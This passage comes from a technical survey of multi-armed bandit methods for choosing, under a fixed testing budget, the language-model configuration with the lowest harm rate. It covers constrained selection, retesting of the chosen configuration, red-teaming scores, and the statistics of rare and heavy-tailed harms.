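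The two results are consistent. The risk of dropping the safest configuration after only 451 tests shrinks slowest as the budget grows, so it eventually becomes the main source of error. But this error requires all seven rivals to look better at once, which happens in about one run in 1,000 with 8,000 tests. The final comparisons matter far more at that budget, and Successive Rejects has the most data for them. By the time early elimination becomes the main risk, errors are too rare to concern any developer.

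An early cut is riskier in Sequential Halving because it drops half the remaining options at once. In the 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues simulated 55 options in ten groups, with one option in the best group, two in the next, and so on up to ten in the worst. The table shows how often each method picked a wrong option over 40,000 runs.

| Method | 3,000 tests | 4,000 tests | 5,000 tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
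| Sequential Halving | 10.2% | 5.9% | 3.2% |
| Successive Rejects | 5.5% | 2.8% | 1.3% |
| Continuous Rejects, cautious version | 7.1% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Continuous Rejects, aggressive version | 4.7% | 1.6% | 0.6% |

Here Successive Rejects makes fewer than half as many mistakes as Sequential Halving at the two larger budgets, the reverse of the running example. The length of the first round probably explains much of this. With 5,000 tests and 55 options, Sequential Halving discards about half the options after 15 tests each, while Successive Rejects discards only one option at a time, starting after 22 tests each. A developer with many similar configurations and a small budget should be cautious about using Sequential Halving.

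Continuous Rejects, Wang and colleagues' own method, can drop an option at any time, once its gap from the others is large enough given how much of the budget the survivors have used. It therefore drops an obviously bad option before its phase would have ended, which leaves more tests for the rest. The cautious version compares the worst option with the next worst, and the aggressive version compares it with the average of the other survivors. Wang and colleagues prove that the cautious version has a better guarantee than Successive Rejects, although it made more mistakes at 3,000 tests in this simulation.

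### What no schedule can do

The Successive Rejects bound divides the budget by the factor L, which grows roughly as the logarithm of K and is 2.22 for eight configurations and 3.96 for 48. A better schedule might in principle avoid this factor. Audibert and colleagues prove a lower limit on the error that does not include it, and that limit applies even to a developer who knows every harm rate and only has to work out which configuration has which. For six years it was unclear whether the factor reflected a weakness in the method or was unavoidable.

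Carpentier and Locatelli showed that it is a real cost. Their theorem says that for every method there is some problem on which the chance of error is at least

(1/6) × exp(−400T/(H1 × ln K)).

The proof uses K problems whose options give yes-or-no results, with success rates between 25% and 75%. Each problem has a different best option, and the problems differ in difficulty. No method can do well on all K, even if the developer has the complete list and only has to find out which problem is the real one.

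Successive Rejects needs the extra tests represented by L because its schedule has to work whether the best option has one close rival, seven, or any number in between. A developer who knew there was only one could put nearly all the tests into the top two options, while a developer who knew there were seven would spread the tests evenly. The extra tests are unavoidable only when many options are close to the best. Fixed-confidence methods don't need them because they can continue testing when a problem turns out to be hard.

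The theorem describes how the required budget grows, but its constants make it uninformative at practical sizes. For eight configurations and an H1 of up to 3,780, as in the running example, it applies only to budgets above about 260,000 tests. With T = 8,000, the formula would give a number indistinguishable from zero. Together, the upper and lower bounds therefore allow any error probability from 0 to 1, so the theory doesn't rank the schedules for this developer.

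Fixed-budget theory also lacks an exact measure of difficulty. Under fixed confidence, Garivier and Kaufmann's T* gives the number of tests that the best method needs for each set of harm rates, at least when δ is very small. In *Open Problem*, Qin (2022) asks whether a similar measure exists for a fixed budget. One conjecture was that T* would also work there. Another was that the best adaptive method would match the best fixed division of tests chosen by a developer who already knew the rates. Qin reports that both are false in general, because there are sets of problems with yes-or-no outcomes and many options where no method reaches either target on every problem in the set.

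Qin's other, more practical question is whether an adaptive method can sometimes do better than uniform allocation and never do worse. Uniform allocation is simple, so a developer might want such a guarantee before giving it up. In the A/B-testing paper, Wang and colleagues compare methods by how fast their errors shrink as the budget grows. They prove that no such method exists for two yes-or-no options, because any method that beats an even split for some pair of harm rates does worse for another pair.

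Wang and colleagues begin their proof with the case where the two options are almost tied. They show that a method that gives one option more than half the tests in this case does worse than an even split for some other pair of rates. A method that never does worse than an even split must therefore divide the tests evenly near a tie.

When two options differ, at 4% and 6% for example, bad luck can make their early results look just like those of two options tied at about 5%. A method given such results divides its tests evenly, because the results are the same as in a real tie. The bad luck that makes an even split fail can then make this method fail too, so its error can't shrink any faster than an even split's.

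A developer loses very little by splitting tests evenly between two configurations. Qin cites a result by Kaufmann and colleagues that, for two options with normally distributed scores and known variances, it is best to divide the tests in proportion to the standard deviations. With the variances of the 4% and 6% configurations, 45% of the tests would go to the safer one and 55% to the other, which saves less than 1% of the tests an even split would need. Successive Rejects and Sequential Halving both split their final tests evenly, so the theorem is no reason to change either of them.

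For three or more options the question remains open. The example with rates of 50%, 30% and 30% shows that Successive Rejects is not the method Qin was looking for, and Wang and colleagues had found no other candidate. *Worst-Case Optimal Multi-Armed Gaussian Best Arm Identification with a Fixed Budget* (Kato, 2024) proves a positive result for a less demanding goal, the best performance on the hardest problem in a class. If scores are normally distributed with known variances, dividing the tests in advance using only those variances is optimal in the limit as the gaps become equal. A developer measuring harm rates doesn't know the variances, because they depend on the rates being measured.

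### Scores that only have to settle down

All of these results assume that each test is an independent draw. *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization* (Jamieson and Talwalkar, 2015) drops that assumption. It considers how to choose among settings for training a machine-learning model, where each "test" is some further training and the score is the model's current error. These scores change as training goes on and eventually level off, at an unknown speed and not always smoothly, rather than varying randomly around a fixed average.

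Their method is Sequential Halving, unchanged, but they prove something different about it. Each option's score only needs to approach some final value, and the aim is to find the option whose final value is lowest. Let tᵢ be the number of tests after which every option's score stays within half of option i's gap of its own final value. From then on, option i can't look better than the best option. Jamieson and Talwalkar prove that Sequential Halving finds the best option whenever the budget exceeds

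2 log₂K × max over i of i(1 + tᵢ),

with log₂K rounded up and the options ranked by their final values. No probability appears, because once the scores have settled far enough the result is certain.

Uniform allocation succeeds whenever the budget exceeds K × t₂, where t₂ is the value of t for the closest rival. Jamieson and Talwalkar also prove that for any budget below this, some sequences of scores make it fail. If the closest rival sets the requirement for both methods, Sequential Halving needs about 12 × t₂ tests for eight options, while uniform allocation needs 8 × t₂. For 48 options, halving needs about 24 × t₂ and uniform allocation needs 48 × t₂, so this guarantee favors halving only when there are many options.

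Under the weaker assumption, the developer doesn't know how quickly the scores settle, and so can never rule out that a poor-looking option would eventually have become the best. For the same reason, the developer can't confirm that the winner is the best, or even close to the best, although the method is still a sensible way to allocate the budget.

Sequential Halving also needs few pauses to compare scores. For K options, Jamieson and Talwalkar count 2K + 1 score readings per run, compared with K(K+1)/2 for Successive Rejects. With 48 options, this is 97 readings instead of 1,176. They tested the methods on prediction tasks, not on safety. With 100 settings of one model, Sequential Halving reached the same low error more than ten times sooner than either Successive Rejects or uniform allocation. Successive Rejects used about as many training steps, so the speedup came from less frequent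 scoring. A developer who uses human judges would benefit in the same way, because the judges could work through a few large batches.

A developer who doesn't know the budget in advance can run the schedule with a small one, then double it and run it again, reusing the earlier results. According to Jamieson and Talwalkar, this takes at most twice the budget that would have been enough.

### Ranking configurations by the worst harm found

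Human red-teaming, in which people try to make a model produce harmful output, breaks the assumption of independent draws. Testers learn which approaches work, so their hundredth attempt is better than their first. They also tend to care more about the worst output they can get than about the average. Jamieson and Talwalkar point out that their framework allows an option's score to be the minimum or maximum of its results so far. They don't discuss red-teaming, so applying their method to it extrapolates from their theorems.

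Suppose testers rate each harmful response from 0 to 10 for severity, and a configuration's score is its highest rating so far. This score can only rise and can't pass 10, so it eventually settles. Testers attack each configuration a set number of times, the developer drops the half with the highest scores, and the process repeats with the rest. The comparison is fair because all the remaining configurations have faced the same number of attempts. If testers attacked some configurations more than others, those would look worse for that reason alone.

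The theorem requires that each configuration's sequence of scores not depend on the schedule. Testers can learn as they attack a configuration, since that depends only on how many attempts they have made on it, but they can't reuse an attack that worked on another configuration, because the score would then depend on when the schedule tested the other one. The developer could give each configuration its own team and forbid the teams to share attacks until the end. But red teams improve by sharing attacks, so this would make the attacks weaker, and differences in skill between the teams could matter more than differences between the configurations.

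Slow convergence is a more serious obstacle. A configuration might produce a severity-10 response once in 1,000 attempts and nothing worse than severity 3 otherwise. The chance that testing has missed the severe response is 72% after the 333 attempts of the first round, 37% after 999, and 10% after the full 2,332. Until that response appears, the configuration looks like one of the safest candidates, and the schedule instead eliminates one that reliably produces moderate harm at severity 5. The theorem still holds, but the required budget depends on how long the scores take to settle, and here they take longer than the rounds allow.

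The final values may also all be equal. A language model that samples its words at random gives almost any response some small probability, so with unlimited attempts testers might get a 10 from every configuration. The configurations would then differ only in how many attempts it takes, which the final value doesn't measure. A developer would want to know the worst harm that an attacker can find in a realistic number of attempts. The theorem doesn't cover that quantity, because it ranks configurations by their final scores rather than their scores after a set number of tests.

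Elimination could still be a reasonable way to organize a red-teaming exercise, since it moves testers' time away from configurations that have already failed badly. The developer should treat a severe failure as a strong reason to drop a configuration, but give much less weight to the absence of one.

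## Meeting limits on several harms, and retesting the chosen configuration

All the methods so far select the configuration with the lowest harm rate. If one candidate refuses every request, its harm rate is zero and these methods will choose it, although nobody would want to use it. Developers usually want the most useful configuration whose harm rates stay within set limits, perhaps 5% for insults and 0.1% for weapons instructions. Statisticians call this problem best feasible arm identification, where each configuration is an "arm" and is feasible if it meets every limit.

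A developer could instead combine usefulness and harm into one weighted score and use the methods already described. But Faizal and Nair (2022) argue in *Constrained Pure Exploration Multi-Armed Bandits with a Fixed Budget* that there is usually no sound way to set the weights. The developer doesn't know in advance what trade-offs the candidates offer, so weights that look reasonable may lead them to choose a configuration that is unacceptable on one measure.

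Faizal and Nair call an option a deceiver if it breaks the limit but does at least as well on the main objective as the best feasible option. More usefulness tests will never rule out a deceiver, so the developer has to show that it breaks the limit. A feasible rival can be ruled out only by showing that it is less useful. A rival that is both less useful and over the limit can be ruled out on either ground, so only the larger of its two gaps matters. The developer must also always confirm that the best configuration is itself within the limit, which is hard if it only just qualifies.

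Faizal and Nair warn that first dropping whatever looks infeasible, and then dropping the least useful of the rest, can be far from optimal. Unlucky early results can make a very useful configuration just inside the limit look infeasible, and the procedure would then drop it before one that is clearly safe but useless. Their method, Constrained-SR, keeps the schedule of Successive Rejects but chooses what to drop using estimates of the gaps just described. It also flags when no option seems feasible, and in that case returns the one closest to meeting the limit.

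*Pure Exploration for Constrained Best Mixed Arm Identification with a Fixed Budget* (Tang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) allows the answer to be a random mixture of configurations. Suppose the limit on the harm rate is 4%, one configuration is useful on 90% of requests with a 6% harm rate, and another is useful on 60% with a 2% harm rate. Sending half the requests to each gives 75% usefulness and exactly 4% harm. Mixing makes sense for limits on averages, such as average spending, but it suits safety badly because half the requests go to a configuration that breaks the limit, and an attacker can retry until that configuration answers.

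### Testing where the estimate is closest to the limit

Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, study the simpler task of sorting options into those above and below a threshold. They compare it to an exam, whereas finding the best option is a contest. Their method is called APT, for Anytime Parameter-free Thresholding. It tests each configuration once, and from then on always tests the one with the smallest value of

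√n × (|p̂ − τ| + ε),

where n is the number of tests the configuration has had, p̂ is its observed harm rate, τ is the limit, and ε is a margin within which mistakes don't count. The chance of putting a configuration on the wrong side of the limit depends mainly on n times the squared distance to the limit. A good division of the tests makes that product equal for all configurations, so APT always tests the one that is furthest behind.

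Suppose the limit in the running example is 7% and ε is zero. If the estimates were accurate, APT would give about 3,470 of the 8,000 tests to each of the 6% and 8% configurations, 390 to each of the 4% and 10% ones, and 280 to the other four together. An even split puts the 6% configuration on the wrong side of the limit about 9% of the time and the 8% one about 12% of the time. With 3,470 tests each, those error rates fall to 0.7% and 1.5%.

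However, starting from a single test is risky when harm is rare. If the 4% configuration's first response happens to be harmful, its observed rate is 100% and its value in the formula is 0.93. The other configurations' values only reach about 0.6 by the end of the budget, so APT will almost certainly never test it again and will report that the configuration breaks the limit. This happens in at least 4% of runs. A developer can largely prevent it by first testing every configuration perhaps 100 times.

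Locatelli and colleagues measure difficulty by H, the sum of 1/(|p − τ| + ε)² over all configurations, which is about 23,000 here. They prove that APT's error shrinks exponentially in T/H and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the exponent once the budget is large. The exponent has no extra factor of log K, unlike in the fixed-budget search for the best option. But the constants again make the bound too loose to be useful, since the upper bound on the error only falls to 5% at about 4.7 million tests.

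APT can use a different limit for each configuration or harm with no extra work, and a developer can stop it at any time. Its drawback is that it classifies everything, and a developer who will deploy one configuration doesn't need to know whether a useless one is at 6.9% or 7.1%.

### Feasibility Constrained Successive Rejects

*Fixed-Budget Constrained Best Arm Identification in Grouped Bandits* (Mukherjee and Moharir, 2026) combines APT with Successive Rejects. Each option has M attributes, and each test measures one attribute of one option. An option is feasible if every attribute's average exceeds a threshold, and the best option is the feasible one with the highest average over all its attributes. For safety, an attribute could be the share of safe responses for one kind of harm, so a 5% limit on harmful responses becomes a threshold of 0.95. *Constrained Best Arm Identification in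 Grouped Bandits* (2024) had addressed the same kind of problem by keeping confidence bounds on each attribute and on the average.

Their method, Feasibility Constrained Successive Rejects (FCSR), sets aside a fraction f of the budget and divides it equally among the configurations as reserves. The rest follows the Successive Rejects schedule. In each round, every surviving configuration goes through three phases:

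1. It gets a fraction 1−g of its tests for the round, spread evenly over the harms.
2. It gets the remaining fraction g according to APT, which concentrates on the harms whose observed rates are closest to the limit.
3. If any harm still appears to break the limit, the developer draws on the configuration's reserve and tests that harm until its observed rate meets the limit or the reserve runs out.

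Mukherjee and Moharir used f = 0.2 and g = 0.3, so the phases get 56%, 24% and 20% of the budget. When a configuration drops out, the remaining ones share what is left of its reserve.

At the end of the round, FCSR scores each configuration that appears to meet every limit by its average result over all the harms, and any other configuration by its result on its worst harm. It then drops the lowest scorer. Only the apparently feasible configurations score above the threshold, so FCSR drops those that appear to break a limit before any that don't, the order Faizal and Nair warned about. The third phase is meant to reduce the risk of wrongly dropping the best configuration. It uses the extra tests only on harms that could cause that mistake, whereas APT alone might use them on a harm that seems just inside the limit.

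That phase also makes configurations that break a limit more likely to pass, because testing stops as soon as the results look acceptable. Suppose a configuration has a 6% rate on some harm, the limit is 5%, and 12 of its first 200 tests on that harm drew a harmful response. With eight configurations and 8,000 tests, its reserve is another 200 tests. If the developer ran all 200 before looking, the observed rate across all 400 tests would be below 5% about 8% of the time. If the developer stops as soon as the observed rate falls below 5%, the configuration passes about 30% of the time. The proof for FCSR doesn't account for this effect, because it bounds the risk of accepting an infeasible configuration using averages over the APT tests alone, while the method's score uses all the tests.

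### The hardness measure and the bounds

FCSR's hardness measure, H_FC, is the largest of three quantities, one for each way of choosing wrongly:

- H_f measures how hard it is to confirm that the best configuration is feasible. It is (K/ln K)/d², where d is the distance from the limit to the best configuration's closest harm rate.
- H_tbp measures how hard it is to recognize infeasible configurations. For each one, add up 1/d² over its harms, then take the largest total and multiply it by K.
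- H2ᴿ measures how hard it is to compare averages. It is the largest i/Δ², as in H2, but leaves out the deceivers.

In an example with eight configurations, two harms and a 5% limit on each harm, the best feasible configuration has a rate of 4% on both. A deceiver has rates of 6% and 1%, so its average is lower, and the other six configurations have rates of 10% on both. H2ᴿ is about 2,200, H_f is 38,500 and H_tbp is 85,000. The deceiver determines the difficulty, mostly because it exceeds one limit by only one percentage point.

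Mukherjee and Moharir prove that FCSR's chance of error is at most

3K² × exp(−T/(32R² × ln K × H_FC)),

where R² is 1/4 for harmful-or-not labels. The theorem requires a minimum budget, which is about 19 million tests in this example. The constant 32 is also too favorable for the settings used in the experiments. One step of the proof bounds the risk of wrongly judging the best configuration infeasible, and at f = 0.2 that step gives 80R² where the theorem has 32R².

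Mukherjee and Moharir also prove that any method has, on some problem, a chance of error of at least (1/6) × exp(−1200T/(ln K × H_FC)), provided the budget is large enough. They prove this lower bound only for problems with as many attributes as options. Because the same quantity appears in both bounds, they call FCSR optimal up to constant factors in the exponent. For harmful-or-not labels, those constants differ by a factor of 9,600.

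The experiments give better reasons to use the method, though none of them concerned safety. Mukherjee and Moharir ran 2,000 simulations of each of four problems, with ten options and five attributes per option. In one problem, nine options had a higher average than the only feasible option but missed the threshold on one attribute by 0.01. FCSR did much better there than the second-best method, Successive Rejects with the same elimination score. It also did best, by a smaller margin, when the best option only just qualified. When every option was clearly feasible, Successive Rejects did slightly better because it used no tests to check feasibility. FCSR also beat the other methods at choosing among three sets of films from real viewer ratings, with both 500 and 1,000 tests.

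### Adding a separate usefulness score

FCSR maximizes the average of the same quantities that it constrains. If those quantities are shares of safe responses, a configuration that refuses everything meets all the limits and has a perfect average, so FCSR doesn't solve the problem this section began with.

An average that included usefulness as one more attribute would still reward reducing harms far below their limits. Mukherjee and Moharir state that their results extend easily to weighted averages, which suggests giving usefulness all the weight and the harms none. A configuration's elimination score would then be its usefulness if it appears to meet every limit, and otherwise the largest amount by which it exceeds a limit. Mukherjee and Moharir don't analyze this version, and H2ᴿ would have to use gaps in usefulness.

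The developer would also need a second set of prompts to measure usefulness. Requests for weapons instructions test only whether a configuration refuses when it should, so the second set would contain ordinary requests, including harmless ones that sound dangerous. With four harms and one usefulness score, an even spread gives usefulness only a fifth of the first-phase tests, which is too few if the feasible candidates are similarly useful. Constrained-SR already has a separate objective, but it assumes that every test measures both the objective and the constraint. A developer could satisfy that assumption by counting an ordinary prompt and a harmful prompt together as one test, but each test would then use twice as much of the budget.

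Bian and Tan (2025), in *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget*, also keep reward and cost separate, and use tests of one option to learn about others. They describe each option by a list of features and assume that reward and cost are each a weighted sum of those features. The 48 configurations made from four optional passages and three filter modes would then need only seven weights for usefulness and seven for one harm, instead of 96 separate averages. This works only if the settings don't interact. If a passage is harmless with the filter on and dangerous with it off, a weighted sum will get at least one of those cases wrong.

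Bian and Tan's method repeatedly finds the option that currently looks best, then randomly draws a plausible set of weights under which that choice would be wrong. It favors tests that would distinguish those weights from the current estimates. Bian and Tan prove that, with normally distributed noise and a single constraint, the error shrinks at the fastest possible rate as the budget grows without limit. FCSR's guarantee has looser constants but holds at finite budgets and covers several limits. In Bian and Tan's main tests, on artificial problems and film ratings, their method generally identified the best feasible option more often than the practical alternatives they tried.

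Many developers are replacing a configuration that is already in use, and want the new one to be no worse on any measure. Zhang, Fiez and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Metric Adaptive Experimental Design Under a Fixed Budget with Validation*, address this problem for website testing. They first use a version of Sequential Halving to search for the candidate most likely to pass on its weakest measure, then compare the candidate it picks with the current version in a separate test on fresh data.

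One of their examples shows why they don't maximize the chance of passing every measure at once. The first candidate is slightly better than the current version on two measures and passes both 19% of the time. The second is much better on one measure and slightly worse on the other, but it passes both 30% of the time because the measure it does worse on is so noisy. Maximizing the chance of passing both would select the second candidate, even though it is worse on one measure. The equivalent for safety scores would be a configuration that passes because its harm rate is poorly measured.

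Zhang and colleagues assume that the developer knows the variance of every measure, but a developer measuring harm rates would have to estimate the variances from early results. In a simulation with 27 candidates, 500 search tests and 100 validation tests, their method's winner passed validation more than 80% of the time even when the variances differed greatly, while ordinary Sequential Halving's success rate fell quickly.

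### Limits that apply during testing

The limits so far apply only to the configuration the developer deploys, but in medicine they often apply to every test. Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021), in *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, consider a trial that compares several drugs, where the researcher must find the best one without giving any patient an unsafe dose. They call a method δ-safe if, with probability at least 1−δ, it never tests anything beyond the safety limit. Their method starts from doses known to be safe and raises them only as the results show that higher doses are safe too.

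This precaution requires more tests. In their simplest model, the minimum number of tests grows with the sum of (1 + r*² + r²)/Δ² over the other drugs, where r is a drug's benefit per unit of side effect and r* is the same ratio for the best drug. The r*² and r² terms account for the extra tests needed to find where doses become unsafe. If both ratios equal 1, these terms triple the minimum.

A language-model developer can usually avoid this problem by testing in a sandbox, an isolated environment where responses reach no users or outside systems. Harmful responses there injure nobody, and the developer needs to see some to measure how often they occur. Limits during testing matter when the developer tries configurations on real users, as in Zhang and colleagues' setting, or lets the model act on real accounts. They can also matter when people have to read disturbing responses to label them.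 In such cases, a developer could follow the drug trial's approach by starting with the strictest filter and relaxing it gradually.

### Why the winner's score is too good

The chosen configuration's observed harm rate from the search tends to be lower than its true rate, because the configuration was chosen partly for that low observed rate. Suppose all eight configurations have a true harm rate of 4% and each gets 1,000 tests. Each observed rate is correct on average, with a standard error of 0.62 percentage points, but the lowest of the eight is about 3.1% on average, almost a quarter below the true rate.

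The bias grows with more candidates and fewer tests. If 48 configurations all have a 4% harm rate and share 8,000 tests equally, the lowest observed rate averages about 1.1%. The bias nearly disappears when one configuration is clearly the best, because luck then has little effect on which one is chosen. In the running example, splitting the tests evenly understates the winner's harm rate by only about 0.05 percentage points on average. But the developer doesn't know beforehand which situation applies, and dozens of similar system prompts are likely to have nearly equal harm rates.

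Limits create another form of the same bias. Suppose ten configurations all have a harm rate of 6%, the limit is 5%, and each gets 200 tests. Each has a 23% chance of showing a rate below 5%, so there is a 93% chance that at least one appears to meet the limit. If looser configurations also tend to be more useful, choosing the most useful configuration that passes will favor those that passed by luck.

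### Reserving tests for the chosen configuration

The remedy is to set some tests aside before the search begins and use them only on the configuration it selects. The developer fixes every setting, runs the reserved prompts once, and reports only those results. The reserved prompts must be new, because rerunning the search prompts, or rewording them slightly, would repeat whatever luck came from the choice of prompts.

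In the running example, reserving 3,000 of the 8,000 tests leaves 5,000 for the search. This raises the chance that Sequential Halving picks the wrong configuration only slightly, from about 0.1% to 0.7%. If the 4% configuration wins, the retest estimates its harm rate to within about 0.7 percentage points at 95% confidence. In about 83% of cases, the retest would also show that the rate is below 5%.

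Stricter limits require more tests. By the rule of three, certifying a harm rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 tests with no harmful responses. Even a configuration that meets the limit can easily produce a harmful response in that many tests, so the developer may prefer to run more tests and allow one or two harmful responses.

| Harmful responses allowed | Fresh tests needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.05% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.01% |
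| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% | 97% |

The developer has to choose a row in advance. Someone who plans for 3,000 clean tests, sees one failure and then extends the retest to 4,700 would certify a configuration with a harm rate of exactly 0.1% about 7.6% of the time, instead of 5%. Moving on to the runner-up after a failed retest also adds another chance for an unsafe configuration to pass by luck. To keep the total risk at 5% across three candidates, the developer would need about 4,100 clean tests on each candidate retested, with fresh prompts each time.

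Checking several limits doesn't require a similar correction if the configuration has to pass all of them. A configuration that breaks a limit can be certified only if it passes the retest for that harm, which happens at most 5% of the time. But each harm needs its own prompts, so certifying that four harms each have a rate below 0.1% takes about 12,000 tests with no failures, more than the entire budget in the running example.

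These figures assume a perfect judge. If the judge misses 16.4% of harmful responses, the rate Maple and colleagues reported for their automated judge, the number of clean tests required rises from 3,000 to about 3,600. False alarms are a more immediate problem, because a judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe responses would flag about 30 in 3,000 even if the configuration never did harm. People therefore need to check every flagged response, using a definition of harm that the developer wrote down before the retest.

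## How rare and heavy-tailed harms weaken or break the guarantees

The examples so far used harm rates of several percent and counted every harmful response equally. The harms that worry developers most, such as usable instructions for a weapon, may appear once in 100,000 responses and do more damage than all the others together. If the developer only labels responses as harmful or not, the earlier theorems hold at any harm rate, but for harms this rare their guarantees require far more tests than anyone can run. Many of the theorems no longer apply if the developer instead scores the size of each loss and that size has no upper limit, and no method can then offer the same guarantees.

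Nearly all the evidence on this subject is mathematical or comes from simulations. The one experiment below that measured safety compared different language models, not configurations of a single model.

### How many tests rare harms take

Suppose one configuration has a harm rate of p, another has 2p, and the developer runs n tests on each. When p is small, the variance of a harmful-or-not label is almost equal to the harm rate, so the difference between the observed rates has a standard error of about √(3p/n). The true difference is p, which reaches 1.645 standard errors, the one-sided 95% level, when n is about 8.1/p. For p = 1 in 10,000, that is about 81,000 tests on each configuration.

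With that many tests, the developer ranks the two configurations in the wrong order about 5% of the time. A significance test at the same 5% level would detect the difference only about half the time, and detecting it 80% of the time takes about 186,000 tests of each configuration.

The comparison depends on the number of harmful responses the developer sees. For any p, running 8/p tests on each configuration produces an average of 8 harmful responses from the safer one and 16 from the other. The table shows how the number of tests needed grows as harm becomes rarer. Its last two columns give the number needed to separate the configurations using two of the racing intervals, with a 5% overall error and a single look at the results.

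| Rates compared | Tests on each for a 5% chance of the wrong order | Kullback–Leibler intervals | Hoeffding intervals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% and 2% | 800 | 5,100 | 88,000 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 8,100 | 51,000 | 8.8 million |
| 0.01% and 0.02% | 81,000 | 510,000 | 880 million |
| 0.001% and 0.002% | 810,000 | 5.1 million | 88 billion |

The Hoeffding column grows as 1/p² because the inequality assumes a variance of 0.25 no matter how rare the harm is. Many of the earlier proofs use this inequality, so their bounds are uninformative for rare harms.

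With too few tests, elimination methods choose nearly at random. Suppose eight configurations produce harmful responses at rates of 1 to 8 per 100,000, and each gets 1,000 tests. The expected number of harmful responses across all 8,000 tests is 0.36, and there is a 70% chance of seeing none. An even split then picks the safest configuration about 13% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random draw. Sequential Halving makes its first cut after 333 tests on each configuration. There is an 89% chance that none of the eight has produced a harmful response by then, in which case the method drops four of them at random.

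Evaluators can do more than wait for rare harms to turn up. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate the probability of harmful outputs, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) steers sampling toward severe behavior while tracking how probable that behavior is.

### A method designed for rare events

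In *Best Arm Identification in Rare Events*, Bhattacharjee, Vijayan and Juneja (2023) study options that almost always return zero and occasionally return something large. Their example is online advertising, where perhaps one viewer in a thousand clicks and only a small share of those who click buy anything. They look for the option with the highest average reward, but the same mathematics of rare events applies when a developer wants the lowest average loss.

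Their method relies on the classical result that if an event has a small probability p, the number of times it occurs in n tests nearly follows a Poisson distribution with mean np. With a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 and 10,000 tests, the chances of seeing zero, one or two harmful responses are about 37%, 37% and 18%. If harms differ in size, each size has its own independent Poisson count, and the total loss follows a compound Poisson distribution.

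To prove that the approximation works, Bhattacharjee and colleagues let the events become rarer and the rewards larger at the same rate, which keeps the averages fixed. In this limit, the evidence a test gives for a rate of p against a rate of q simplifies to p ln(p/q) + q − p. Garivier and Kaufmann's lower bound then implies that any fixed-confidence method needs an average of at least 31/p tests in total to tell p from 2p with a 5% chance of error, or about 310,000 tests when p is 1 in 10,000.

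Bhattacharjee and colleagues use the simpler formula inside a version of Track-and-Stop, which repeatedly calculates how best to divide the tests. They ran it in four simulations with a permitted error of 1%. In the easiest, with three options that produced a reward about once in a thousand tests, the exact method used 0.93 million tests and 620 seconds of calculation, and the approximate method used 0.98 million tests and 52 seconds. In the hardest, with five options, the exact method used 14.9 million tests and 152 seconds, and the approximate method used 16.9 million tests and 24 seconds. Saving calculation by running slightly more tests benefits an advertiser who shows millions of advertisements at almost no cost, but not a developer, whose tests cost far more than the calculation.

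Their analysis of how best to divide the tests is more useful to a developer. The option with the rarest payouts determines the order of magnitude of the total number of tests. Every option except the best two needs only enough tests to produce a few nonzero results. However, the method requires a known upper limit on each option's reward, and this becomes the main difficulty once losses vary in size.

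### When one loss outweighs all the others

Configuration A causes a loss of 1 in 1% of its responses, so its average loss is 0.01. Configuration B causes a loss of 10,000 in one response out of 100,000, so its average loss is 0.1, ten times that of A.

Suppose the developer runs 10,000 tests on each configuration. A shows about 100 small losses, and its observed average is close to 0.01. B's observed average is never close to its true average. In 90% of cases B shows no loss, so the developer chooses it. In the other 10%, B's observed average is at least 1, which is at least ten times the true average.

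In this example, more tests reduce the chance that B shows no loss, to 37% after 100,000 tests and 5% after 300,000. But the developer doesn't know that 300,000 tests are enough. A configuration that causes a loss of one million once in 10 million responses has the same average loss as B, but would need 30 million tests to reach the same 5%. If losses have no upper limit, any number of tests the developer chooses will be too few for some possible configuration.

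### Why no method can guarantee the right choice

Glynn and Juneja proved a formal version of this observation. They consider fixed-confidence methods whose error guarantee must hold for every set of distributions in some broad class. If the class allows arbitrarily large values, the expected number of tests is infinite on every problem, including easy ones, even if the best option beats the others by a known margin.

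The proof can be adapted to losses as follows. Let A be the safest configuration. Suppose it is replaced by A′, which behaves exactly like A except that it causes a huge loss L with a tiny probability ε. This raises the average loss by about εL. If L is large enough, A′ is worse than the other candidates, and a method that meets its guarantee must choose one of them instead. The method must therefore distinguish A from A′, but it has almost no evidence for doing so until the huge loss occurs.

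The inequality behind Garivier and Kaufmann's lower bound quantifies this. When δ is 5%, the expected number of tests on A times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between A and A′ must be at least 2.65. The divergence is about ε, so A needs at least 2.65/ε tests. If L is unbounded, ε can be arbitrarily small while εL stays large, so no finite number of tests is enough.

Glynn and Juneja look for the option with the largest average reward, so in their version the options that look poor need infinite testing, because any of them might have a rare but very large reward. With losses, the option that looks safest needs infinite testing, because it might have a rare but very large loss. Agrawal and colleagues prove the same result in their 2019 paper and trace it to Bahadur and Savage, who showed in 1956 that no effective test can decide whether an average is zero when the statistician knows only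 that the average exists.

The theorem also covers light-tailed losses, for which very large values are extremely improbable, because a developer who knows that the tails are light still doesn't know how light. The developer can still make a choice, and it may well be right, but the theorem rules out a certificate that holds whatever the losses turn out to be.

A firm upper limit on the loss makes a guarantee possible again, but the number of tests is practical only if the limit is low. If the developer knows that no loss exceeds 10,000, the hidden disaster must have a probability of at least 9 in a million to make A worse than B. By the same inequality, the developer must test A at least 290,000 times. If the limit is a billion, the minimum rises to 29 billion tests.

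### Assuming that extreme losses are rare enough

A weaker assumption is a limit on a moment of the loss, meaning the average of some power of it, such as its square. Suppose the developer knows that the average squared loss is at most c. Any loss larger than u is less than its square divided by u, so all such losses together contribute at most c/u to the average loss. The developer can then cap every loss at u, knowing that this lowers the average by at most c/u.

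Glynn and Juneja show that capping losses above u is better than discarding them. Recording each such loss as zero can understate a configuration's expected loss by up to c/u, while recording it as u can understate it by at most c/(4u). The worst case for capping is a configuration whose nonzero losses all equal 2u.

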